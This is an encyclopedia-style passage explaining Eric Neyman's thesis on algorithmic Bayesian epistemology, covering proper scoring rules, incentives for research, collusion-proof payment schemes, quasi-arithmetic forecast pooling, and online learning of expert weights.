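# Algorithmic Bayesian epistemology: Eric Neyman's theory of forecasting and aggregation

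## The thesis, its question and the tools it uses

Algorithmic Bayesian epistemology is the study of how to reason with probabilities when some practical obstacle rules out using all of the evidence. Eric Neyman (2024) coined the name in his Columbia University doctoral thesis in computer science, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, and proved a set of theorems on the subject. Most of them concern forecasts: how to pay people for them, how to merge several into one, and when people who have come to agree are also likely to be right. He did much of the work with his adviser, Tim Roughgarden, and most of the rest with other co-authors.

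Epistemology is the study of knowledge, and Bayesian epistemology treats beliefs as probabilities. An observer starts with a *prior*, the probability they assign before seeing any particular evidence, and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose one person in a thousand has some disease. Someone who knows nothing else should put their own chance of having it at 0.1%. They then take a test that comes up positive ten times as often in people with the disease as in people without it. A positive result multiplies their odds of having the disease by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999, which raises the probability to about 1%.

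Combining several tests can be harder. Suppose the patient takes five tests, and some come back positive and others negative. If the tests' errors are independent, the patient can adjust the odds once for each result. But test B may tend to give a false positive whenever test A does, and then counting both as fresh evidence moves the odds too far. Or tests B and C may detect different sub-types of the disease, so that each catches cases the other misses. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer in all these cases if the patient knows how the tests relate to one another. Often nobody has that data, but the patient still needs to estimate the probability of disease.

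Neyman loosely defines algorithmic Bayesian epistemology as Bayesian reasoning "under constraints that prevent complete assimilation of all existing information". The word "algorithmic" refers to the algorithmic lens, computer scientists' term for taking a problem from another discipline and looking for the best solution that someone could actually carry out. The thesis tries to apply this approach to belief. The standard example of the approach is auctions. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which comes from economics, sells many items to many bidders in a way that maximizes the bidders' total benefit. But the bidders' preferences may be too complicated to write down, and even if they are known, finding the best allocation can take an infeasible amount of computation. Computer scientists therefore look for auctions that people can run and that still achieve a large share of that maximum.

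The obstacles come in four kinds. The patient with five tests lacks *information*. *Computation* is the obstacle when all the evidence is available but working out what it implies would take too long. Weather forecasters face both, since their measurements are patchy and their models run on some of the world's fastest supercomputers. *Communication* is the obstacle when two people hold different evidence and don't have time to tell each other everything. *Strategic behaviour* matters when the people with the information have interests of their own. Chapters 6, 7 and 9 of the thesis deal with missing information, Chapter 9 also with computation, Chapter 8 with communication, and Chapters 3, 4 and 5 with strategic behaviour. Neyman gives computation little space because it already has a vast literature and he was looking for neglected questions.

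Neyman describes the thesis as theory, and it doesn't offer practical advice for predicting the future. Nearly every chapter draws on the same small set of mathematical tools. In the thesis, an *expert* is anyone or anything that supplies a forecast, such as a meteorologist, a weather model or an AI system. The *principal* is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it.

### Paying for an honest forecast

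Suppose a principal wants to know whether tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and asks an expert who believes the chances are 70%, 20% and 10%. It seems sensible to tie her payment to accuracy, and the obvious way is to pay her an amount equal to the probability she gave to the weather that occurs.

Neyman uses this scheme to show how easily such payments can reward false reports. If the expert reports her true belief, she gets 0.70 with probability 70%, 0.20 with probability 20% and 0.10 with probability 10%, for an average of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she gets 1 with probability 70% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.70, so she earns more by lying. Under this scheme, any expert who thinks one outcome is the most likely should claim to be certain of it, and the principal never learns how confident she really is.

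A *scoring rule* is any payment that depends only on the forecast and the outcome. It is *proper* if an expert who wants the highest expected payment has exactly one best report, namely her true belief. (Many authors call this "strictly proper", and let "proper" cover rules under which honesty merely ties for best, such as paying nothing whatever happens.)

Two proper scoring rules turn up throughout the thesis. The *quadratic score*, also known as the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the forecast and the perfect forecast, the one that would have put 100% on what happened. If the expert reports 70/20/10 and the day is sunny, she misses by 0.3 on sun, 0.2 on cloud and 0.1 on rain, so her score is −(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = −0.14. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that she gave to what happened, here ln 0.7, or about −0.36. Under either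 rule the temptation to claim certainty disappears:

| Payment | Expected score for reporting 70/20/10 | Expected score for claiming certain sun |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic score | −0.46 | −0.60 |
| Log score | −0.80 | −∞ |

A proper scoring rule remains proper if the principal adds a constant to it or multiplies it by a positive number. Adding 2 to the quadratic score, for instance, removes the negative scores, so the expert never owes money. No constant does this for the log score, because an expert who gives zero probability to an event that then happens loses an infinite amount.

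The two rules differ most near the extremes. If a yes/no event happens, an expert who had said 0.01% instead of 1% scores only 0.04 worse under the quadratic score, but 4.6 worse under the log score. So a principal who cares about telling rare events from very rare ones has a reason to choose the log score. The log score also depends only on the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, not on how the expert divided the rest. When there are three or more outcomes, the only proper scoring rules with this property are the log score and rescaled versions of it.

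### One curve behind every proper scoring rule

There are infinitely many other proper scoring rules, and a theorem the mathematician Leonard Savage published in 1971 yields all of them. It starts from the *expected score function*, G, which gives the score an honest expert expects for each belief she might hold. For the quadratic score, G is the sum of the squared probabilities, minus 1. At 70/20/10, G is −0.46, as in the table. For the log score, G is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

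Both functions are lowest for an expert who has no idea and highest for one who is sure. Both are also strictly convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph lies above it. Savage showed that G is strictly convex for every proper scoring rule and, conversely, that any smooth, strictly convex G belongs to exactly one proper scoring rule.

The construction is easiest to see for a yes/no question. The horizontal axis shows the probability of "yes", from 0 to 1, and the graph is a strictly convex curve. When the expert reports a probability x, her score comes from the tangent to the curve at x. Her score is the tangent's height at 1 if the answer turns out to be yes, and its height at 0 if the answer is no.

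Take the quadratic score, whose curve is G(p) = 2p² − 2p. A report of 0.4 touches the curve at a height of −0.48, where the slope is −0.4. Following the tangent to the right-hand edge gives −0.72, and following it to the left-hand edge gives −0.32. Those are the quadratic scores of a 40% forecast when the event does and doesn't happen. With more than two outcomes a tangent plane replaces the line:

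score(x; j) = G(x) + ∇G(x) · (δⱼ − x)

Here x is the reported distribution, j is the outcome, ∇G is the gradient of G (its slope in each direction) and δⱼ is the forecast that puts 100% on j.

Under a rule built this way, an expert maximizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose that she believes 0.7 but reports 0.4. Her expected score is the average of the heights of the tangent at 0.4 at the two edges, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Because the tangent is straight, that average is its height at 0.7, which is −0.60. If she had reported 0.7, her expected score would have been G(0.7) = −0.42. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so any false report lowers her expected score.

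The cost has a name, the *Bregman divergence*. It is the vertical gap, at the true belief y, between the curve and the tangent at the report x:

D(y ‖ x) = G(y) − G(x) − ∇G(x) · (y − x)

In the example the gap is 0.18. Neyman points out that the same quantity also measures honest error. If the correct probability is y and the expert sincerely believes x, the divergence is how much her mistake lowers her score on average. If she believes x today and then learns something that moves her to y, the divergence is how much the news raises her expected score.

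For the quadratic score, the divergence is the squared distance between the two forecasts. For the log score, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from information theory, and the order of the forecasts matters a good deal. By convention, the better-informed forecast goes first. The divergence is 1.61 if the report is 1% and the right answer is 50%, but only 0.64 if the two are swapped.

Divergences also let a principal ask for quantities, such as how many millimetres of rain will fall. If the payment is minus the divergence between the actual amount and the reported one, the expert's best report is the mean of her distribution, whichever strictly convex G the principal picked. But no payment based on a reported variance and the eventual rainfall makes honesty optimal. A principal who wants the variance has to ask for the mean rainfall and the mean of its square, then subtract the square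 of the first from the second.

Any strictly convex G therefore gives experts an incentive to report honestly, so the principal can choose one for other reasons, such as rewarding experts for doing more research (Chapter 3). However, preventing several experts from colluding requires each expert's payment to depend on the others' reports (Chapter 4).

### Combining several forecasts

A principal who asks several experts for a probability may need to combine their answers into one. In one of Neyman's examples, a meteorologist has to give the governor of Florida a single probability that a hurricane will hit Miami, and three equally trustworthy weather models give 10%, 25% and 70%. The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the probabilities, which is 35% with equal weights. The *logarithmic pool* is the weighted average of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), converted back into a probability, which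 is about 31% with the same weights.

The gap can be much larger than four percentage points. In Neyman's example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under Bed 1 and seen nothing, so she gives that bed 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A second expert has done the same with Bed 2. Anyone who hears them both should be nearly sure that the monster is under Bed 3. The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities, so it gives Bed 3 only 49.98%, the same as each expert did. With several outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives Bed 3 94.6%.

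A deeper reason for a Bayesian to use log-odds is that Bayes' rule adds the strength of each new piece of evidence to an expert's prior log-odds. If the experts started from the same prior, averaging their log-odds gives the belief of an imaginary expert whose evidence was of average strength. Adding up the evidence may seem more natural than averaging it. Which one the principal should do depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, and this is the reason for extremizing, or pushing the pooled forecast further from the prior, which Chapter 7 covers.

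The linear pool is simple, and simple averages often beat more complicated methods that fit past data too closely. Its probability for rain also depends only on the experts' probabilities for rain, however they divide the remainder between sun and cloud. The logarithmic pool lacks that property, but it gives the same result whether the experts update on a piece of public evidence before the principal pools their forecasts or the principal updates afterwards. A method that keeps a forecast that all the experts share can't have both properties unless it always copies the same expert. These properties don't settle the choice between the pools, so in Chapter 5 Neyman looks for an answer in the scoring rule used to pay the experts.

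How well any pool performs depends on who knows what. An *information structure* describes this in full. It specifies the possible states of the world and their probabilities, the signal each expert would receive in each state, and the value in each state of the quantity being forecast. For example, it specifies whether two experts who each saw a coin land heads saw the same flip or different ones. Almost every principal lacks such a description, as the patient with five tests did.

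### Estimating what a circuit does

Chapter 9 is about estimation without experts. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a string of bits into a single bit, and the task is to estimate the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1. Trying random inputs works well but doesn't explain why the fraction is what it is. Neyman wants an algorithm that estimates the fraction from arguments about the circuit's structure. *Linearity* requires the estimate for a circuit to equal the average of two estimates, one with a given input bit fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. *Respect for proofs* requires that, given a proof that the true fractions satisfy some linear inequality, the estimates satisfy it too. He found an efficient algorithm with both properties. He also proved that, unless P = PP, no efficient algorithm can have both properties and *0-1 boundedness*,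 which requires every estimate to lie between 0 and 1. An efficient algorithm with all three could count the solutions of logical formulas, a notoriously hard problem.

The assumption P ≠ PP amounts to saying that no algorithm can do such counting in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is unproved, but the breakthroughs of 2026 have not refuted it. OpenAI's algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October counts solutions, but its running time grows with the number of variables n roughly as 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. That is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. In November, Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post about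 another breakthrough, that nobody knows whether polynomial-time counting is possible. So the impossibility result stands, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis can no longer be cited to argue that such an estimator would need exponential time.

The two properties that an efficient algorithm can satisfy are rather weak. A follow-up paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), concludes that an estimator can have both and still behave unnaturally. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the AI safety organisation where Neyman now works, has since adopted a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes it as estimating a neural network's average output from its structure at least as well as random sampling could in the same computing time. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents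 a method that does substantially better than sampling for wide networks with random, untrained weights.

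## Paying experts for careful and honest forecasts

Every proper scoring rule gives an expert an incentive to report her true belief, but she may have put little effort into forming it. An expert who knows nothing about a yes/no question can honestly say 50%, though the principal would usually prefer her to do some research first. Proper scoring rules differ in how much research they encourage. Neyman, George Noarov and Matt Weinberg worked out which rule best encourages research in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020), which became Chapter 3 of the thesis.

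### How much research a rule buys

In their model, a coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, its bias, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The principal will flip the coin tomorrow and wants to know the chance of heads. Today the expert can flip it as many times as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. If she sees k heads in n flips, she should believe the chance of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

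Weather forecasting works in much the same way. Forecasters run between five and 100 simulations from slightly different starting conditions. If 60% of them show rain in New York next week, the forecast is roughly a 60% chance of rain. Each simulation is like a practice flip that takes computing time.

A principal can strengthen any rule's incentive by doubling all the payments, so comparing rules requires a common scale. Neyman and his co-authors normalize each rule so that an expert who says 50% gets nothing, and an expert who knows the bias exactly gets 1 on average. The normalized rules differ in the second derivative of the expected score function, G'', which measures how sharply the function curves at each probability. After normalization, G''(x) is 24 everywhere for the quadratic score and 5.18/(x(1 − x)) for the log score.

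To see why the bend matters, suppose the expert has seen five heads in eight flips, so she believes 60%. One more flip will move her to 7/11 (about 64%) if it lands heads or 6/11 (about 55%) if it lands tails. On average her belief stays at 60%. But G curves upwards, so its average height at the two new beliefs is greater than its height at 60%. Under the quadratic score the difference is 0.024, so the flip is worth making if it costs less than that.

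More generally, after n flips the expert's belief is close to p, and the next flip moves it up by about (1 − p)/n or down by about p/n. The variance of that movement is about p(1 − p)/n². Her expected score rises by half the variance times the bend in the curve:

gain from one more flip ≈ p(1 − p)G''(p)/(2n²)

She should stop when the gain drops to c, which happens after about √(p(1 − p)G''(p)/(2c)) flips. For c = 0.001, the formula gives these figures:

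| Rule | Flips if p = 0.5 | Flips if p = 0.05 | Precision for squared error (best rule = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | 55 | 24 | 0.946 |
| Log score | 51 | 51 | 0.990 |
| "hs" rule | 48 | 73 | 0.997 |
| Best rule for squared error | 43 | 66 | 1 |

Before normalization, the "hs" rule pays an expert −√((1 − x)/x), where x is the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred. Shalev Ben-David and Eric Blais had used it in a proof about randomized algorithms.

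Under the log score, the expert flips the coin the same number of times whatever its bias, because G'' cancels the factor p(1 − p). Under the quadratic score, the expert soon stops flipping a coin that nearly always lands tails. The best rule instead encourages the most flips when the bias is near 0 or 1, even though biases near 50% are harder to estimate. Encouraging flips costs less near 0 and 1, because bending the curve at some probability raises the payments only for biases more extreme than that one, and few biases are more extreme than one near the edge.

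### The incentivization index

The number of flips determines how accurate the forecast will be. After n flips, the expert's squared error is about p(1 − p)/n on average. Substituting the number of flips from the formula gives √(2c) times √(p(1 − p)/G''(p)), and averaging over all possible biases gives her expected squared error. The same reasoning works if the principal cares about the error raised to some other power ℓ. The part of the answer that depends on the scoring rule is the *incentivization index*:

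Ind^ℓ = ∫₀¹ (x(1 − x)/G''(x))^(ℓ/4) dx

The chapter's main theorem is that, as c approaches zero, the average ℓ-th power of the error approaches c^(ℓ/4) times the index times a constant that is the same for every rule. So a rule with a lower index produces smaller errors than one with a higher index when c is small enough. It wasn't obvious that such an index would exist, because one rule could have beaten another at c = 0.1, lost to it at 0.01 and won again at 0.001.

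The derivation above makes two simplifications. It assumes that the expert's belief already equals p and that she looks only one flip ahead. Most of the proof shows that neither matters in the limit. Her belief is far from p too rarely to affect the average, and an expert who plans further ahead makes only slightly more flips.

Neyman and his co-authors then found the rule that minimizes the index. For squared error, the best payment for a probability x above one half is a constant plus a multiple of x^(4/3). (The thesis prints the exponent as 5/3 in its worked example, but its general formula gives 4/3.) The last column of the table shows the best rule's typical error divided by each rule's own.

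The differences in error are small. At c = 0.001 the typical error is about 5.7 percentage points under the best rule or the log score, and 6.0 under the quadratic score. The differences in payment are larger. Multiplying the payments by some factor has the same effect as dividing c by it, so the theorem also gives the extra payment needed to match the best rule's error. It is about 25% for the quadratic score, 4% for the log score and 1% for the "hs" rule. Squared error is the quadratic score's own measure of error, its Bregman divergence, so it is odd that the quadratic score does worst of the three.

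The ranking changes if the principal cares more about avoiding large errors. Among these three rules and the well-known spherical score, the "hs" rule is best for absolute and squared error, and the log score is best for the fourth power of the error. The quadratic score is almost perfect for the sixteenth power, at 0.999, and the spherical score is best from about the 64th power up. The largest errors tend to come from coins with a bias near 50%, where the quadratic score induces the most flips. As the power approaches infinity, the best rule makes the spread of errors the same at every bias.

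A principal who wants careful forecasts of ordinary yes/no questions therefore has good reason to use the log score and little reason to look for a more unusual rule. But even after normalization, both the log score and the "hs" rule expose experts to unlimited losses, and many experts would refuse such a contract.

The theorem is also limited to yes/no questions and to rules that treat "yes" and "no" alike. It is exact only as c approaches zero, although simulations with more expensive flips gave qualitatively similar results. It assumes that research consists of independent, equally costly observations and that all biases are equally likely at the start.

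The choice of rule can matter much more under a different model of research. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) considers an expert who decides only whether to make an effort, but who may forecast several quantities at once. In that setting, the quadratic score can be very far from optimal, and so can the natural approach of scoring each forecast separately and averaging the results. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025) applies this line of work to finance, where a junior investment professional's pay affects how hard they research private deals.

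Neyman's theory also assumes that experts care only about their average payment. A risk-averse expert facing the quadratic score should move her report towards 50%, because that narrows the gap between her payment if the event happens and her payment if it doesn't. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) looks for the rules that keep such an expert honest, and for the one among them that gives her the strongest incentive to gather information.

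### How experts can collude

Hiring several experts creates another problem, because they can earn more by agreeing on what to report. Suppose three experts think the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%, and the principal pays each of them the quadratic score plus 1. If they are honest, their payments add up to 1.76 if it rains and 0.56 if it doesn't. If they all report their average, 60%, the totals are 2.04 and 0.84, so together they earn 0.28 more whether or not it rains.

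The expert who believes 90% wouldn't agree to this without compensation, since she expects to earn less by saying 60%. But the group can promise each member what her honest report would have earned plus a third of the extra 0.28, so all three are certain to gain.

Chun and Shachter (2012, first presented in 2011) called this *arbitrage* in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*. They proved that for a yes/no question, under every proper scoring rule, any group of experts who disagree can profit by all reporting a suitable average of their beliefs. This average is the pooled forecast that Neyman studies in Chapter 5. Under the quadratic score the profit grows with the square of the disagreement, so two experts at 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as two at 40% and 60%. The experts don't need to know about the scheme. A website could collect their forecasts, pay them what the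 principal would have paid, submit the average in everyone's name and keep the difference.

If the principal pays by the quadratic score and wants only the plain average of the experts' forecasts, colluders who all report that average cost her money but don't distort the answer. Usually she wants the individual forecasts too, because she may trust some experts more than others, want to track who is accurate, or seek further opinions if the first few disagree. She also can't rely on the colluders to report the average. In the rain example, any common report from about 54.6% to 63.7% guarantees the group a profit.

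Making the experts compete doesn't solve the problem. A principal could pay each expert the difference between their score and the average score of the whole group. The payments then add up to zero, so the group as a whole can't gain. But Chun and Shachter showed that any smaller coalition of two or more still can, at the expense of everyone else. They asked whether any proper payment scheme makes arbitrage impossible, and wrote that "it seems unlikely". Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found one that works if the principal forbids forecasts too close to 0 or 1. However, the payments grow exponentially as she allows forecasts closer to 0 and 1.

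### A payment scheme without arbitrage

Neyman and Roughgarden answered the question in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021), the basis of Chapter 4. A *contract function* is a payment scheme in which each expert's payment may depend on everyone's reports. With m experts, theirs pays expert i the following amount if outcome j happens:

payment = S(pᵢ; j) − (m − 1)² S(p̄; j) + α p̄ⱼ

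S is the quadratic score, pᵢ is the expert's report, p̄ is the average of the other experts' reports, and p̄ⱼ is the probability that average gives to j. The constant α can be any negative number, or any positive number that is at least 2(m − 1)² times the number of outcomes. An expert's own report affects only the first term of her payment, so she does best to be honest if she acts alone.

The proof that no coalition can profit has two steps. The first is to show that *a coalition's total payment depends only on the average of its members' reports*. Take a yes/no question, and let an expert's error be 1 minus the probability she gave to what happened. Her quadratic score is −2 times her error squared. The factor (m − 1)² turns the square of the others' average error into the square of their summed error. The first two terms of the payment are then a difference of two squares, which factorizes:

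2 × (sum of all errors) × (sum of all errors − 2 × own error)

The first bracket is the same for everyone, and the second contains the expert's own error only once, unsquared. A coalition's total payment therefore depends on its members' errors only through their sum, and the α term also depends only on sums. Replacing each member's belief with the coalition's average leaves the sum unchanged, so colluders no longer gain from doing this, as they did under the quadratic score.

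The second step is to show that *changing the average loses money under some outcome*. With a negative α, the coalition's total falls whenever its members give more probability to the outcome that happens. If they raise their average forecast of rain, they lose money if it rains, and if they lower it, they lose money if it stays dry. With more than two outcomes, they lose under the outcome whose probability they raised the most. For the three experts in the example, with α = −1, the totals are:

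| What the experts report | Total if it rains | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Their true beliefs (40%, 50%, 90%) | 1.08 | 5.28 |
| All say 60% | 1.08 | 5.28 |
| All say 70% | −0.48 | 7.92 |
| All say 0% | 18 | −3 |

Each expert earns more by being accurate, but this lowers her colleagues' total pay by more than it raises hers, so the group earns less for being right. The α term handles the case where everyone outside a coalition of two gives some outcome zero probability. Without it, the two could gain under that outcome and lose nothing under the others.

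The scheme would be awkward to use with a large panel, because each expert's payment would depend mostly on other people's forecasts. With 11 experts, an expert's own score can change her payment by at most 2, while the term for her colleagues' accuracy can change it by 200.

### Collusion that pays on average

Arbitrage is a risk-free gain, and Neyman points out that his contract function still allows riskier collusion. Suppose every expert is sure it will rain. If they all say so, each earns only α, which is negative. If they all say it certainly won't rain, they expect to earn far more. None of them thinks it could stay dry, but they would lose money if it did, so this isn't arbitrage.

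The experts don't have to agree with one another for this to work. In the last row of the table, all three report that there is no chance of rain. None of them believes this, but each expects the group to earn more this way than by being honest. The expert who believes the chance is 40% expects 5.4 instead of 3.6, the one at 50% expects 7.5 instead of 3.18, and the one at 90% expects 15.9 instead of 1.5.

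Neyman calls this *expected arbitrage*. A contract function allows it if some coalition can misreport without any member expecting the coalition's total payment to fall, while at least one member expects it to rise. He also proves that the members can then split the money so that none expects to lose by colluding and at least one expects to gain. With two experts, the principal can prevent this by paying each the difference between their score and the other's, because the two payments always sum to zero. For three or more, Neyman left open whether any proper contract function prevents expected arbitrage, and he has put the chance that none does at 70%.

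Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, offered a randomized solution. After the experts report, the principal pairs them at random and pays each their quadratic score minus their partner's. In a variant, she arranges them in a random ring and compares each expert with the one before.

The proof for pairs covers only colluders who are partnered with each other, so that their payments cancel out. But colluders can also profit when they have different partners. Suppose two of four experts believe 40% and 60%, and agree to say 50%. If the draw pairs them together, their total is zero whatever they say. If it doesn't, they gain 0.04 between them whether or not the event happens. Averaged over the draw, they gain either way, so the scheme doesn't prevent even ordinary arbitrage. On average, both of Edwards's schemes pay each expert their own score minus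 the mean score of the others. That is a rescaled version of the competitive scheme that Chun and Shachter had already shown to be vulnerable, and Neyman's question appears to still be open.

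## Choosing a pooling method to match the scoring rule

A principal with honest forecasts from several experts still has to choose between the linear pool, which averages their probabilities, and the logarithmic pool, which averages their log-odds. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) argued that the choice should depend on how the principal scores the experts. Their paper became Chapter 5 of the thesis.

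They start from the idea that choosing a scoring rule means judging which differences in probability matter. If a major hurricane may hit a city, a 0.1% chance may not justify any preparation, a 1% chance may justify a good deal, and a 10% chance may justify an evacuation. An official who needs these distinctions would choose the log score. Now suppose a well-informed weather model gives 0.1% and a poorly informed one gives 20%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives about 10%, almost all of it from the poorly informed model, while the logarithmic pool gives 1.6%.

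A consultant looking for the closest races in an election hardly cares whether a candidate's chance is 0.1% or 1%, so he might as well use the quadratic score and a plain average of the forecasts.

### Averaging what experts have at stake

Neyman and Roughgarden turn this intuition into a formula using an expert's stake in the outcome. For a yes/no question, her stake is her score if the answer is yes minus her score if it is no, which equals the slope of the expected score function G at her forecast. Under the quadratic score, the stake at a forecast of p is 4p − 2, which hardly changes between 1% and 0.1% (from −1.96 to −2.00). Under the log score, it is ln(p/(1 − p)), which changes from −4.6 to −6.9 between the same two forecasts.

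The *quasi-arithmetic (QA) pool* is the forecast whose stake is the weighted average of the experts' stakes. For any number of outcomes, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the pooled forecast p* satisfies

∇G(p*) = Σ wᵢ ∇G(pᵢ)

Under the quadratic score, the entries of the gradient are twice the probabilities. Averaging the gradients therefore averages the probabilities, which gives the linear pool. Under the log score, each entry is the logarithm of a probability, plus 1. Averaging these and undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome. Rescaling the means to add up to 100% gives the logarithmic pool. (The rescaling adds the same constant to every entry of the gradient, which leaves the differences between outcomes unchanged.)

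So the two best-known scoring rules lead to the two best-known pools. As far as Neyman and Roughgarden know, nobody had pointed this out before.

### A guaranteed profit

Their main argument for the QA pool concerns an aggregator who has to forecast a question she knows nothing about. A client will pay her according to a proper scoring rule. She hires experts and pays expert i a share wᵢ of what the same rule gives for that expert's forecast. She then looks for the report that maximizes her worst-case profit.

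Suppose the rule is the quadratic score, and two experts with equal weights say 10% and 50%. If the event happens, their scores are −1.62 and −0.50, so the aggregator's share of the bill is −1.06. If it doesn't happen, the bill is −0.26. Her profit depends on her own report:

| Aggregator's report | Profit if it happens | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.220 | 0.180 |
| 25% (logarithmic pool) | −0.065 | 0.135 |
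| 30% (linear pool) | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 40% | 0.340 | −0.060 |

Only a report of 30% guarantees her a profit of 0.08. If the client had used the log score instead, her best report would have been the logarithmic pool, 25%, which would have earned her 0.11 whatever the outcome.

The general proof uses Savage's construction, in which the tangent to the curve at an expert's forecast gives that expert's scores at the two edges of the graph. The weighted average of these tangents is a straight line below the curve, and its heights at the edges are what the aggregator pays the experts in each outcome. Moving this line straight up until it touches the curve brings it to the point where the curve's slope equals the weighted average of the experts' slopes, which is the QA pool. The raised line is the tangent at that point, so its heights at the edges are what the aggregator receives. The aggregator's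 profit is the same in both outcomes because the line rose by the same amount everywhere.

No other report can match this. The tangent at any other point passes below the curve at the QA pool, so it is lower there than the raised line. If one straight line is lower than another at some point between the edges, it must also be lower at one edge or the other, where the aggregator earns less.

With more than two outcomes, planes replace the lines, and the profit is the same for every outcome that the pool gives a positive probability. The profit is positive unless all the experts agree. The theorem also means that an aggregator who reports the QA pool always scores at least as well as she would on average by reporting the forecast of an expert picked at random according to the weights.

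The profit equals the average Bregman divergence between the pooled forecast and the experts' forecasts. The QA pool minimizes this average, so the experts would be less wrong on average if it were the correct probability than if any other forecast were. Adamčík and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew had already studied pooling by minimizing Bregman divergences. Neyman and Roughgarden added the link to how the experts are paid.

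### Why the pool can still be wrong

The guarantee doesn't make the QA pool the correct Bayesian posterior. A principal who knew the information structure would report the posterior, whatever the scoring rule. The scoring rule affects the choice of pool only because the principal doesn't know how the experts' evidence is related and settles for worst-case protection.

Even the divergence argument depends on what the principal thinks the experts know. The QA pool treats the pooled forecast as the truth. If the principal instead thinks that exactly one expert has the correct probability, and each expert's weight is the chance of being that expert, she should treat the experts' forecasts as the truth, which reverses the order of the divergence. The linear pool is then best under every proper scoring rule, including the log score. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*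 (2026) covers the log score, for which the linear pool minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence in one order and the logarithmic pool minimizes it in the other.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each pool is exactly right. Suppose a question mentions "Cambridge", which is equally likely to mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, the correct forecast is 55%, which is the linear pool of the two. But if two models start from a prior of 50%, see independent evidence and both arrive at 80%, the correct forecast is 94%, while every QA pool gives 80%.

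According to *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), the linear pool is intuitively better for redundant information and the logarithmic pool for independent sources. But even the better pool can miss the correct forecast by several percentage points. If the two models with independent evidence had forecast 30% and 80%, the correct forecast would have been 63%, but the logarithmic pool would have given 57% and the linear pool 55%.

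### Axioms and overconfidence

Neyman and Roughgarden also show that QA pools are the only methods with certain properties. They build on 1930 work by Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo, who characterized quasi-arithmetic means of ordinary numbers. In the version for yes/no questions, each forecast has a weight representing the amount of evidence behind it. Pooling forecasts adds their weights, and the order and grouping of the forecasts don't matter. The result changes smoothly with the weights, and shifting weight towards the higher of two forecasts raises the result. If all the experts give the same forecast, the pooled forecast is the same as theirs. The median lacks some of these properties, because shifting weight between two experts leaves the median unchanged until it suddenly jumps.

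The requirement about agreement rules out the correct answer of 94% in the example with independent evidence, so the axioms are least convincing when the experts know different things.

QA pooling also connects two definitions of overconfidence. By one definition, an expert is overconfident if her forecasts imply a higher total score than she gets. By the other, she is overconfident if she would have scored better by moving all her forecasts towards indifference, that is, by QA-pooling each of them with the forecast that earns the same score whatever happens (usually 50%). Neyman proved that the definitions are equivalent for any scoring rule that meets two mild conditions.

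Whether an expert counts as overconfident or underconfident can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 100 events, of which three happen, and a 70% chance to each of another 100, of which 80 happen. Under the quadratic score, her forecasts imply an expected total of −44.0 and she gets −39.9, so she is underconfident. Under the log score, they imply −66.7 and she gets −67.4, so she is overconfident. The results differ because the log score gives more weight to her mistakes near zero.

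### Learning whom to trust

A principal who asks the same experts many questions can learn the weights from the experts' track records instead of taking them as given. QA pooling makes this easier because the pool's score is a concave function of the weights.

This follows from the max-min theorem. If two sets of weights each produce a pooled forecast, the weights halfway between them produce the QA pool of those two forecasts. By the theorem, this pool scores at least as well as the average of their scores, whatever the outcome. Because a concave function has no local maximum below its global maximum, a learner can improve the weights by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises the score. With a mismatched pool, concavity can fail. In the table above, the logarithmic pool did worse than the experts' average quadratic score when the event happened.

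The argument relies on a condition called *convex exposure*, which means that any weighted average of the gradients of G at several forecasts is also the gradient of G at some forecast. Every continuous proper scoring rule satisfies it for yes/no questions, and the quadratic and log scores satisfy it for any number of outcomes. The max-min theorem holds even without this condition.

The learning method is online gradient descent. The learner starts with equal weights. After each outcome, she works out how a small change in each weight would have affected the score, takes a step in the direction of improvement, and adjusts the result so that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The steps shrink over time. Her *regret* is the difference between her total score and that of the best fixed weights in hindsight, which may be much better than any single expert. For m experts, T questions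 and a bounded score, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that

regret ≤ 3M√(mT)

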